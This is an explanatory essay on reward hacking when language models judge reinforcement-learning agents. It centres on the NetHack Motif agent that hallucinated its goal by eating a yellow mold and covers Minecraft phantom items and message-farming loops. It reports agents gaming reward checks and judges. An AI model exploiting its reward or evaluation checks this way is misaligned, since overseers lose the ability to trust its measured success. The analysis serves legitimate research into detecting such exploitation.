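# How reinforcement learning agents exploit rewards given by language models

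## How a language model's judgement becomes a reward, and where it can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a setting such as a video game, a kitchen or a conversation, then receives a reward, a number that represents how well things went. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a home cleaning robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. For a chatbot, the actions are words, the policy is the language model itself, and the reward is a grade on the finished answer.

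A cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter can earn that reward by putting things where they belong or by stuffing them under a table. The second outcome is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, or exploitation, in which training makes a behaviour more frequent because it earns reward without achieving the intended task. The problem is older than language models, but designers now often use a language model to do the scoring, and some agents have learned to do what the model scores highly instead of the intended task.

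### Why designers ask a language model for the reward

In chess, a few lines of code can check whether the agent won, but most tasks are harder to score. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes robot rewards that track coloured pixels in part of a camera image to detect when an object is in the right place. Such code is fragile, and someone has to rewrite it for each task. Other goals are hard to put into code at all. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) mentions a "versatile" negotiator. It is unclear what formula would capture versatility, but a person can give an example of it, and a language model can compare that example with a record of what the agent did.

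Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3's judgement as a reward. Their prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's examples or description of the desired behaviour, a text account of what the agent had done, and a question about whether the behaviour met the objective. A small program converted the model's reply into a 1 or a 0, which the learning algorithm used as the reward. Across three kinds of game, the resulting agents were on average 35% more accurate than the baselines, measured against the users' true objectives.

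A language model whose judgement is used as a reward is called a judge, as is a vision-language model used in the same way, which takes images as well as text. The judge's verdict is a proxy for what the designer cares about. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) formally states the hope that increasing a good proxy will also increase the true reward.

### Four ways to turn a judgement into a number

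Some designers ask the judge only for comparisons. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this with the dungeon game NetHack, which prints short messages about events. The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of messages and picked the better one or neither. *Motif* then trained a reward model, a separate network that gives each message a numerical score r, to reproduce those preferences. The network's predicted chance that message a beats message b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), so a message scoring one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. The agent trains on the network's scores rather than directly on Llama 2's choices, so errors can come from the original preferences or from the network's imitation of them.

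Another approach bases the reward on similarity to a written goal. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a language model suggested goals for an agent in a survival game, and a captioning program described each thing the agent did. A text encoder turned the caption and the goal into vectors. The reward was the cosine of the angle between them, which approaches 1 as the vectors line up, or zero if the cosine was below a set threshold. Other systems compare a camera image with the written goal in the same way. All of these systems reward similarity without checking whether the agent achieved the goal.

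A vision-language model can score a video of a robot attempting a task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against two such judges. Robometer takes the instruction and eight frames of an attempt, and outputs a probability of success. RoboReward-8B grades the attempt from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The judge usually gives a written answer a yes or a no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, and YES earns a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. The task is harder for the judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), which see the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The reward depends on how strongly the judge favours "Yes" over "No" as its reply. Wang thinks a judge in this position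 scores plausibility rather than correctness, which seems right for any problem the judge cannot reliably solve itself.

Language models can also write the code of a reward function. In that case, the program scores the agent's behaviour and the model never judges it.

### False positives and the pressure to find them

A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge accepts or scores highly. In one of Wang's problems, the agent had to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that are false positives. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this rate by submitting the same worthless string as the answer to 471 mathematics problems and counting how often the judge marked it correct.

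How much a false positive matters depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the policy towards higher reward. Sampling several answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest shows the effect without any training. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a phrase that the judge scores above every correct answer. With two samples, the chosen answer contains the phrase about 2% of the time. With the same judge, this rises to 63% for a hundred samples and nearly 100% for a thousand.

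More training steps also add pressure, and a more capable agent can too. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example with a hand-written reward, the average speed of traffic near a motorway ramp. Small policy networks let their car merge, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp. This kept the other traffic moving quickly but stranded the car's passengers.

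A common measure of this pressure is KL divergence, which shows how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. It is the average, over outputs the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. For a policy that either writes a stock phrase or does something else, raising the phrase from 1% to 2% of answers gives a divergence of about 0.004 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), while raising it from 1% to 50% gives about 1.6 nats.

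Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward changes predictably with a policy's KL divergence from its starting point within one training method, but that this divergence is unsuitable for comparing methods because they reach the same reward at very different distances. A policy can also change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

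Many of the text experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If the judge accepts one of eight answers, the normalization that Lyu and colleagues use gives about +2.5 for the accepted answer and −0.35 for each rejected one. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each accepted answer gets only +0.35, and if it accepts all eight, nothing changes. A bad answer can therefore become more likely even if its reward is low, as long as that reward is above the group's average.

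### Three things that can be fooled

Suppose a robot has to pick toys off a bedroom floor and put them in a box. After each attempt, a camera photographs the room, and a vision-language model judges whether the room is tidy. A scale under the box also registers the job as done once the box holds three kilograms. The robot earns reward from both the model's judgement and the scale.

It might heap the toys in a corner, and the model might still answer "tidy" even though the photograph shows the heap plainly. The error is then in the model's judgement. Robometer made this kind of error with Luo and colleagues' robots when it scored opening the wrong drawer about as highly as opening the right one.

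Suppose a language model rewards a robot for tidying a room, judging the result from a photograph. If the robot pushes the toys under the bed, the photograph shows a clear floor, and a careful person looking at it would also say "tidy". The mistake comes from the image, which doesn't show where the toys went. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that fooled its reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp. Text descriptions carry the same risk. If a captioning program misdescribes what the agent did, the language model can compare the caption with the goal correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

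Finally, the robot might drop a brick into the box. The scale would wrongly register success, without any mistake by a judge. The scale is an environment check, a hand-written program that marks a task as complete. Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack agent passed a check of this kind without finding the Oracle, the character it had to reach. It ate a hallucinogen, which could make another monster appear to be the Oracle.

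The right repair depends on which of these failures has happened. A better judge would catch the heap in the corner, but the toys under the bed require a second camera, and the brick requires a better check. An older distinction separates tampering, where the agent corrupts the process that generates its reward, from gaming, where it earns undeserved reward with that process intact. Skalse and colleagues call the line between the two somewhat imprecise. The robot that hides toys under the bed is hard to classify because it makes the picture misleading without touching the camera or the judge.

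### When an error becomes exploitation

All judges make mistakes, but many of those mistakes do little harm in training. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on rewards from a vision-language model, while the researchers also recorded the true reward. The two rewards differed systematically, but they rose together, and no exploitation appeared within the training budget.

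For exploitation, the policy has to produce the behaviour, the judge has to reward it, and the policy then has to do it more. Take away the scale and suppose the bedroom robot makes 100 attempts before training and 100 after, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Judge's verdict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys in the box | tidy | 20 | 35 |
| Toys under the bed | tidy | 5 | 55 |
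| Toys still on the floor | not tidy | 75 | 10 |

Before training, the five hidden piles are only judge errors, since the clumsy robot sometimes knocks toys under the bed by accident. But most attempts at this stage get no reward, so an attempt that hides the toys stands out from its group as much as a real success does, and training reinforces both. By the end, the judge accepts 90 attempts, of which 35 are real successes. The false-positive rate over the robot's own failures has risen from 5 in 80 (about 6%) to 55 in 65 (about 85%). The judge would still give every photograph the same verdict as before, but the policy now produces many more of the failures that the judge wrongly accepts.

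Other flaws in the same judge might never matter. The judge might also accept a room with a bedsheet thrown over everything, but if the robot never pulls the sheet off the bed, it never receives that reward and so can't learn to exploit the flaw. Or the judge might accept one cluttered room in twenty at random, whatever the robot did, which adds noise to the reward without favouring any one way of failing.

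Lyu and colleagues apply this distinction when they measure exploitation. They track the share of outputs that show a given pattern and are wrong, but still win the judge's approval. They count exploitation only when that share is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive evaluations.

True success also rose in the bedroom, from 20 to 35, so some formal definitions would not count the robot's behaviour as reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as growth in the bias while true reward stays flat or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the true reward of a base policy as its threshold. Both definitions miss a robot that hides the toys in more than half its attempts while also tidying up somewhat more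 often, but counting how often it hides them would catch it.

Skalse and colleagues ask a more general question, which is whether there are any two policies where the proxy scores one higher and the true reward scores the other higher. They prove that such a pair exists for practically every imperfect proxy when all possible policies are considered. This is a good reason to be cautious about proxies in general, but we cannot use it to identify which training runs went wrong.

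### What a documented case needs

The basic evidence is a pair of curves that track judged reward and true success during training, with true success measured by something the agent earns no reward for. Luo and colleagues read the positions of drawers and blocks from the simulator's internal state, which their judges never see. Lyu and colleagues use a rule-based answer checker hidden from the policy. On a simulated nut-assembly task, Gumbsch and colleagues saw the judged reward climb while true success stayed at zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows a milder pattern, in which the judge's score rises sharply and accuracy on test problems peaks early.

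A flat success curve can have causes other than the judge, though, so a good study also includes training the same policy on the true signal. Wang did this with policies of two sizes whose accuracy had not detectably improved under the judges. When rewarded for correct answers instead, the larger policy gained about five percentage points. The smaller one still showed no detectable gain, so the judges alone cannot explain its flat accuracy.

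The measure of true success also needs checking. The program that the NetHack agent exploited both supplied part of its reward and counted its successes, so by that count the agent was doing well. Klissarov and colleagues found the problem when they looked at how the agent played and saw that it almost never left the first level of the dungeon.

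## The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws everything with text characters. The player is an @ sign, monsters are letters and other symbols, and a line at the top of the screen shows what just happened ("You kill the newt!"). To win, the player has to go down through more than 50 levels, take an amulet from the bottom and escape with it. The game builds a new dungeon every time, so an agent can't memorise a route, and a player whose character dies has to start again from the top.

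*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) connected the game to standard reinforcement learning software and proposed seven tasks that are easier than winning. One was to maximise the in-game score, but score is a poor guide to progress. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. Another task looks much harder to exploit. The agent has to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels, and it earns nothing until it stands next to her.

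This all-or-nothing reward makes the task very hard to learn. The agent must survive several levels of monsters, take the right one of two branches and search each level for the stairs. Until it first succeeds, it gets no reward for progress. Küttler and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps each, using four characters, and also tried a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Apart from one lucky episode, none of the agents found the Oracle.

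Klissarov and colleagues designed Motif to give an agent in this position small, frequent rewards based on what a language model considers a good sign.

### How Motif makes a reward out of game messages

Motif starts by having Llama 2 70B compare pairs of messages. The researchers drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million observations that earlier agents had collected. For each pair, they prompted the model to recall information about NetHack and its goal, then analyse the two messages before giving its preference. In one sentence, they instructed it to value a higher score, for instance from killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. The prompt did not mention the Oracle.

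This approach only works if the model knows the game. Llama 2 70B could summarise NetHack accurately, while FLAN-T5 XXL called it a first-person shooter. Llama 2's judgement was still imperfect. In one case, it compared a message about a staircase leading up and an orcish helmet with a message about solid stone. It sensibly preferred the first, but partly because it thought the upward staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon.

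The next step is to fit the reward model to these preferences. If r is a message's score, the formula for the chance that message a beats message b simplifies to

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Training adjusts the scores to make Llama 2's choices as likely as possible. Where Llama 2 had no preference, training pushes the predicted chance towards one half. The predicted chance depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of two points means an 88% chance that Llama 2 prefers the higher-scoring message, whether the scores are 1 and 3 or 101 and 103. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point, and the researchers had to rescale them before using them as rewards. They subtracted the average, divided by the standard deviation, reduced the reward for messages that kept recurring within an episode, and set everything below the median to zero.

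Finally, the agent trains on the sum of two rewards, one from the reward model and one from the environment. In the Oracle task, the researchers multiplied the environment's reward by 10 and the reward model's by 0.1. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), which later used the same task, gives the environment's reward as 50 for reaching the Oracle and zero otherwise. If Klissarov and colleagues used the same figure, one success was nominally worth 5,000 messages scoring one standard deviation above average. The message rewards could guide an agent that had never found the Oracle, but they counted for little once it had a way to collect the larger reward.

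### What the agent learned to do

Motif seemed to work very well. Pierluca D'Oro, who co-led the project, reports in the 2023 post *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack* that the agent completed the Oracle task 30% of the time. Dharna and colleagues, retelling the story in their 2026 collection, give the figure as 40%. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without demonstrations from expert players.

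The researchers then looked at how the agent was succeeding. It stayed on the first level, surviving for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appeared. This monster's corpse is a hallucinogen, and the agent killed the mold and immediately ate it. A hallucinating character sees monsters with random appearances that keep changing. The agent would normally attack a monster that came close, but now it stood beside one without fighting until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The environment then declared the task complete.

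The environment check that made this possible only tests whether the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent. On a human player's screen that symbol is an @ sign, which many other characters share. The learning environment instead gives the agent a grid of more specific numerical codes, drawn from 5,991 that cover monsters, objects and parts of the dungeon. The Oracle has its own code, so standing next to a shopkeeper would not satisfy the check. But the codes represent what the game displays, and hallucination changes how a monster is displayed without changing the monster itself.

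In the comments on the post, a reader raised a problem with D'Oro's description. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so the chance of seeing the Oracle on any one turn is tiny. The reader calculated that the agent would have to spend about 137 turns beside a monster to have a 30% chance of seeing it, and a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive that long. One of the project's two lead authors looked at the agent's behaviour again and found that pressing "Enter" changes the hallucinated appearances without any game time passing, so the monster can't attack. The agent stood next to the monster and pressed the key until the Oracle appeared.

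This makes the exploit much easier than it appears in the original account. If every press picks one of the 385 types at random, the agent has an even chance of seeing the Oracle within 267 presses and about a 93% chance within 1,000. The hard part is probably surviving long enough to meet a yellow mold and then getting next to another monster before the hallucination wears off.

The success rates of 30% and 40% come from this same check, so the agent's true success rate must have been close to zero.

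D'Oro calls the behaviour wireheading, which means an agent interfering with its own reward signal or with the senses that signal depends on. The term fits in that the agent altered its own perception and the check relied on the same display, but the agent didn't change the check or the game's code. Eating a yellow mold is an ordinary move that human players can also make, though it doesn't help them find the Oracle.

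### Two agents that went down the dungeon instead

A small change to the prompt's wording removed the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second version that called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement with respect to the goal. They collected new preferences on the same pairs, fitted a new reward model and trained a new agent, again with the environment's reward added. That agent went down through the levels to look for the Oracle, as the designers had intended.

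Nobody could have predicted this difference by reading the two prompts. The same rewording did not significantly change performance in the score task. Klissarov and colleagues think it mattered in the Oracle task because success there is so narrowly defined, and a slight change in preferences can lead the agent to a different way of achieving it. That seems plausible, but they compared only two wordings. Their result is good evidence that the outcome is sensitive to the prompt's wording, but much weaker evidence that any particular phrase protects against exploitation.

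The researchers also corrected the success check in a version of the task called "oracle-sober", where the agent succeeds only if it is next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. An agent trained on both rewards could still solve this version, though less often than the original.

We should expect a lower success rate once the easy route is gone, but the agent could still succeed. This means the intended task was possible and Motif's reward could help an agent make the real descent, even though training arrived at the yellow mold trick while the loophole was open.

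The table compares the main training set-ups.

| Reward used in training | Check used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's reward only | original | never found the Oracle and learned nothing useful |
| Message reward only | original | explored cautiously but did not complete the task |
| Both rewards, first prompt | original | hallucinated the Oracle, with 30% or 40% counted as successes |
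| Both rewards, reworded prompt | original | went down the dungeon to find the Oracle |
| Both rewards, first prompt | no hallucination allowed | found the real Oracle, but succeeded less often |

*MaestroMotif* (2024), a follow-up to Motif by several of the same researchers, replaced the Oracle task with reaching the Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives. Their stated reason was unrelated to the exploit. A player has to pass through the Delphi to win the game but doesn't have to meet the Oracle. The new goal also depends on where the agent is rather than on what a nearby monster looks like, so the agent can't meet it by hallucinating.

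### Did combining the rewards cause the problem?

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that each reward leads to aligned behaviour when an agent trains on it alone, but the two together lead to misaligned behaviour. D'Oro explains that an agent trained only on the environment's reward can't survive long enough to learn the trick. The language model's reward makes the agent more capable, which gives it more ways to exploit the environment's reward.

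Neither reward produced the exploit by itself, but their sum did, so the combination clearly mattered in these experiments. There is also reasonable evidence that the message reward alone encourages sensible play. Agents trained on it explored carefully and went deeper only when it was fairly safe. They killed the player's pet in about 33% of games, though this varied a lot, compared with 99% for agents trained on the game's score.

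It is harder to accept that the environment's reward was aligned. An agent trained on it alone did no harm because it did very little, as D'Oro acknowledges by calling its behaviour "incompetent". The environment's check would have accepted a hallucinated Oracle even without Motif, so an agent trained only on this reward would have had an incentive to eat the mold if it had become good at surviving. Like the bedsheet flaw in the bedroom example, this flaw did no damage until an agent could exploit it. Combining the rewards therefore seems to have exposed a fault in one of them, whereas the term "misalignment by composition" suggests that two sound rewards produced a bad one.

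The description is useful in practice because someone who tested each reward separately would have seen one agent that played sensibly and another that achieved nothing, and might well have concluded that the rewards were safe to combine. D'Oro suggests that the same could happen to chatbots, whose developers often combine several rewards. The NetHack result is a reason to test the combination itself, but it is little evidence of how often such combinations go wrong.

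The agent did not fool the language model, because Llama 2 compared short messages for signs of general progress in the game, and nobody asked it whether the agent had found the Oracle. Llama 2 didn't suggest the trick either. A commenter on D'Oro's post who had talked to an author said the agent had stumbled on the strategy during reinforcement learning. A stronger language model would not necessarily have prevented the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents completed the Oracle task much more consistently with preferences from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. If most of those completions were hallucinated, as they were in the runs the researchers inspected, then the stronger model made the exploit more frequent.

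### What the message reward contributed

The message reward might have taught the agent general skills, such as fighting and staying alive, that made a rare trick achievable. Or it might have reinforced parts of the trick more directly.

Klissarov and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, according to Dharna and colleagues. On this account, Motif made the agent's search more powerful, so the agent came across unusual features of the game that earlier agents had never met. The failure of other methods gives this some support. Klissarov and colleagues tried three bonuses that reward novelty, and none made meaningful progress on the Oracle task, with or without the environment's reward. They also tried a version of Motif without the language model, which treated all messages as equally good. That failed too, so a general push to explore, or to make messages appear, wasn't enough in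 their experiments.

But general skill can't be the whole explanation. The agent trained with the reworded prompt went down several levels and found the real Oracle, which is arguably harder than waiting for a yellow mold, yet it did not use the trick. The two agents differed in exactly which messages they were rewarded for, and perhaps in luck.

Those details fit the second explanation quite well. With the original prompt, the reward model gave high scores to messages about killing monsters and to messages offering the agent a corpse to eat. An agent that has learned to kill monsters and stand on their corpses already does much of what eating a yellow mold requires. The last part of the strategy required the agent to stop fighting. The message reward encouraged fighting, so only the environment's reward gave the agent a reason to stop.

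The first success could then have been an accident. If a hallucinating agent happens to spend ten turns next to monsters before it dies or the effect wears off, its chance of seeing the Oracle at least once is about 2.6%. This is small, but training runs contain a huge number of episodes, and a single success brings a very large reward. After a few such accidents, training would make the agent more likely to wait beside a monster, and pressing "Enter" would make the strategy far more reliable. This order of events is a guess, since nobody has published a record of the first successes, but it would explain how the agent learned a long and peculiar sequence of actions without anything like a plan.

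Later work by Zheng and colleagues makes it less clear that a language model's judgement is needed. They tested a simpler reward based on how closely the words of a game message matched those of a written goal, using a fixed table of word vectors instead of a language model. On the Oracle task and several others, this reward came close to Motif or equalled it, though an earlier version that didn't discourage repeated messages failed completely. They also repeated Motif with the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on the Oracle task, whereas the gap between the sizes of Llama 2 had been large.

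Zheng and colleagues knew that agents could cheat on the Oracle task but kept it because it was still difficult. Their success rates count both real and hallucinated Oracles, so we can't tell from them which route the agents took. If the word-matching agents also ate yellow molds, the exploit didn't require a language model's knowledge of NetHack. If they went down the dungeon instead, a simple reward can get an agent to the real Oracle. Counting how often each agent was hallucinating when it succeeded would show which they did.

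Another useful experiment would train an agent on the message reward first and then switch to the environment's reward alone. If the agent still found the trick, that would support D'Oro's account, in which the message reward mattered because it built up skills, and would show that the agent didn't need both rewards at once. If the agent failed, the continued rewards for kills and corpses would look more important. The existing comparisons can't separate these possibilities, because the agents trained with the message reward either received it throughout or never received the environment's reward.

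A change to the game also slightly complicates comparing Motif with the agents of 2020. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that agents in the learning environment couldn't eat most of the items they were carrying, and changed the game to let them. The exploit depends on eating, so this change may have made it easier to discover. All of their own agents probably played the modified game, in which case the change doesn't explain the differences among them.

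### Phantom items in Minecraft

Dharna and colleagues describe another case of an agent with a lot of human knowledge and a faulty check. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. The agent got its human knowledge by learning to imitate people in a large collection of online videos. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining particular items, with no language model judging its behaviour.

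The game had a glitch. If a player clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item would appear in the inventory without the player having made it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it as obtained, so the agent learned to collect rewards this way. It could get credit for a crafting table without having a real one, which it needed to make a wooden pickaxe. As a result, it never learned to make the pickaxe, one of the simplest tools in the game.

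A second agent avoided this problem. It had learned from videos of only the first few minutes of play, in which people nearly always make a crafting table and some basic tools. The researchers suspect that this gave it stronger habits of gathering and crafting properly. Once an agent can use real tools to get better materials, phantom items reduce its total reward, because each one brings a quick reward but blocks larger ones later.

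Comparing the Minecraft agents with the NetHack agents suggests that giving an agent human knowledge doesn't consistently make it more or less likely to use exploits. In NetHack, a language model's preferences helped one agent reach a trick that agents without them never found, while slightly different preferences led another agent to the intended solution. In Minecraft, broad knowledge of how people play did not prevent the exploit, but more focused knowledge of the opening minutes apparently did. The comparison is loose, though, and the researchers' explanation of the difference between the two Minecraft agents is still a hypothesis.

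The tasks also differ in whether cheating hurts the agent later. A phantom crafting table leaves the Minecraft agent worse off for the rest of the game, so an agent that has learned to do better has a reason to stop using the glitch. The Oracle task ends as soon as the check finds the right symbol, so the agent never needs the real Oracle.

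## NetHack agents rewarded for event messages

The yellow mold trick depended on a faulty environment check, but Motif's message reward also has a weakness. The reward model receives only one line of game text, without the map, the character's health or earlier messages. Any action that makes the game print a high-scoring message therefore earns the reward, whether or not it brings the agent closer to winning.

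NetHack shows a message on about 10% to 20% of screens, so most steps in ordinary play earn no reward. An agent that keeps walking into a wall can get a message on every step, five to ten times as often as in ordinary play. Whether this earns more reward depends on how the reward model scores the message.

### Which messages score highly

Klissarov and colleagues ran their trained reward model on a held-out set of messages and listed those with the highest and lowest scores. Many of the high scores make sense. "The door opens." is near the top, along with messages about descending the stairs, finding a hidden door and killing a newt. Opening a door isn't an achievement in itself, but it often leads somewhere new, so rewarding it gives the agent a useful signal before it finds anything on the other side.

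The same list includes "It's a wall.", which appears when the player walks into one. This high score is surprising because Llama 2, when asked to compare the very similar message "It's solid stone." with an empty message, sensibly replied that neither showed any progress. The reward model may have imitated Llama 2's preferences badly, or Llama 2 may have misjudged the wall message in other pairs, but the published examples don't show which. Another high-scoring message reports the footsteps of a guard on patrol, which a player can hear just by waiting on a level that contains a vault.

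Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general preference for longer messages, which they thought might make the reward worse. NetHack often puts several events on one line, so this preference could reward an agent for being somewhere eventful even when the events are bad for it. Length seems to be one of several influences on the score, since "It's a wall." scores high and one of the lowest-scoring messages is a sixteen-word reprimand.

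Other prompts produced other oddities. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three that told Llama 2 to value only gold, only going down the dungeon, or only combat. They then listed the messages that rose furthest in the ranking compared with a prompt that gave no advice about what to value. (A message can appear on these lists without having one of the highest scores overall.)

The message "In what direction?" came first on the lists for both gold and descent. The game displays it when a player starts an action that needs a target, such as a kick. Klissarov and colleagues connect the message with doors, which might have gold or unexplored rooms behind them. But starting a kick in the middle of an empty room also triggers the message, so an agent could collect the reward without going near a door.

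The message "Really attack the little dog?" scored much higher with the combat prompt than with the default prompt, which had given messages about attacking the pet some of the lowest scores. The game displays this question before the attack happens, and the default answer is no. An agent could therefore earn the reward by starting an attack on its own pet and then canceling it.

Some of these errors are harmless. The descent prompt also raised the reward for a message announcing a full moon. That message depends on the date on the computer's clock, and no action can make it appear, so training can't teach an agent to seek it.

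All of this evidence comes from rankings, which show what an agent could be rewarded for. Klissarov and colleagues do not report any agent that learned to walk into walls, start pointless kicks or threaten its dog. Training agents with the three prompts changed their behaviour as intended. Compared with the prompt that gave no advice, the gold prompt led to 106% more gold, the combat prompt to 150% more kills and the descent prompt to 17% more descents. The last figure is much smaller, perhaps because the descent prompt's reward also encouraged exploring each level, but descending is also harder than fighting weak monsters such as newts.

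### Reducing the reward for repeats

These agents did not train on the raw scores. For a message m, the reward was

r(m) / N^β if r(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here r(m) is the reward model's score after rescaling, N is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode, and β controls how quickly the reward shrinks. Klissarov and colleagues set β to 3 and the cut-off ε to the median score.

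With β = 3, the first appearance of a message earns r, the second r/8, the third r/27 and the tenth r/1,000. The total for 100 appearances is

r × (1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … + 1/100³) ≈ 1.202r.

Without the correction, the same 100 appearances would earn 100r. The table shows the total for other exponents.

| β | 10 appearances | 100 appearances | 1,000 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10r | 100r | 1,000r |
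| 1 | 2.93r | 5.19r | 7.49r |
| 2 | 1.55r | 1.63r | 1.64r |
| 3 | 1.198r | 1.202r | 1.202r |

With β = 1, the total reward keeps growing slowly for as long as the agent repeats the message. With any exponent above 1, the total stays below a fixed limit. An agent can still collect the reward for walking into a wall, but doing it again in the same episode earns almost nothing more.

The count applies to each exact message separately. Killing ten newts earns about 1.2r if the game prints the same line each time, while killing ten different kinds of monster earns about 10r. The correction therefore encourages variety, which is mostly what a designer would want in a game about exploration. But messages that differ only slightly, such as finding two, three or four gold pieces, also have separate counts, so each earns its full reward.

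The penalty also applies to real progress. An agent that starts on the first level needs at least four descents to reach the fifth, where the Oracle might be. If each descent prints the same message, the first earns r and the next three together earn about 0.18r. Going further is then worthwhile only if the agent is rewarded for new things it meets on deeper levels, or gets a reward from the environment.

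Klissarov and colleagues added the cut-off to remove noise from the imperfect judge's low scores. The message "It's a wall." still earns a reward because its score is far above the median. The cut-off also gives dull messages and very bad ones the same reward of zero.

### What happened without the penalty

Klissarov and colleagues tested other values of β on the task of maximising the game's score. Performance was similar across a wide range of values, but the agents failed when β was 0. Llama 2 had favoured messages about objects such as armour and weapons, because picking up better equipment usually helps a player, but the actions available to the agents did not let them use those objects. According to the researchers, the agents got stuck in endless loops, pursuing things they could not achieve.

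The researchers don't describe a loop move by move, but the rankings suggest how one could work. One high-scoring message is "You see here a runed dagger.", which an agent triggers by stepping onto the dagger. If the agent can't pick the dagger up, it can step off and back on to print the message again. With β = 0, it earns the full reward each time, so it has no incentive to leave.

This is observed exploitation, because training produced a repeated behaviour that earned message rewards while performance on the task suffered. It's the only clear case of message farming in the Motif experiments. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how many loops occurred, so we don't know how much of an episode they took up.

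The judge's preference for equipment was reasonable for someone playing the full game, but this agent lacked the actions needed to make use of equipment. Adding those actions might have turned some of the rewards into useful guidance, whereas the repetition penalty only removes the benefit of repeating the loop.

### Labelling messages during training

Motif collects all of its judge's preferences before the agent starts training. Zheng and colleagues built a system called ONI that queries the language model during training instead. As the agent plays, ONI sends game messages, most recent first, to a language model on a separate machine and uses the answers to update the reward. The language model is much slower than the game, and it labelled about 810,000 messages in a run of two billion steps.

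Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of using the labels:

- The simplest version stores each message with a label of "helpful" or "unhelpful". A helpful message earns 1, and an unhelpful or unlabelled one earns 0.
- A second version trains a network to predict these labels, so it can also reward messages that the language model has not labelled.
- The third asks for preferences between pairs of messages and learns a score from them, as Motif does.

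In the first two versions, finding a few coins earns as much as finding a rare artefact, which makes easily triggered messages relatively more rewarding than they are under Motif's graded scores. The prompt includes an instruction to label "You hear someone counting money." as extremely helpful because the sound suggests that there is gold nearby, so an agent earns that reward without finding the gold.

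In ONI's stored-label version, the judge labels each message only once during training, and the system reuses that label whenever the message reappears. The judge therefore can't detect when an agent starts triggering a message repeatedly to collect reward. Labeling the message again wouldn't help much, because every copy is identical and the judge receives no information about how often it has appeared.

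ONI therefore uses the same correction as Motif, dividing the reward by N³, in all of its main experiments. Zheng and colleagues do not report any agents farming messages. They trained agents on the message reward alone and measured experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places visited. All three versions made meaningful progress on these, and the version with the label-predicting network beat Motif on three of the four. An agent that spent most of its time triggering the same message would be unlikely to make this much progress, although milder farming could go unnoticed.

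Zheng and colleagues removed the penalty only from their word-matching reward, which then failed completely. Repeated messages are a likely cause, but they do not describe what those agents did. The failure is evidence that the penalty matters, but it is not an observed case of farming.

In another failure, the pairwise version of ONI did not learn when Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate messages before collecting preferences. The agent had met about 70,000 different messages, and the blank message, which appears constantly in play, was now no more likely to be selected than any other. The researchers suspect that the reward model never learned reliable scores for the most common messages. If so, the judge's accuracy matters most on the messages the agent sees most often, because a small error there affects a large part of the reward.

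### Shorter memories and better prompts

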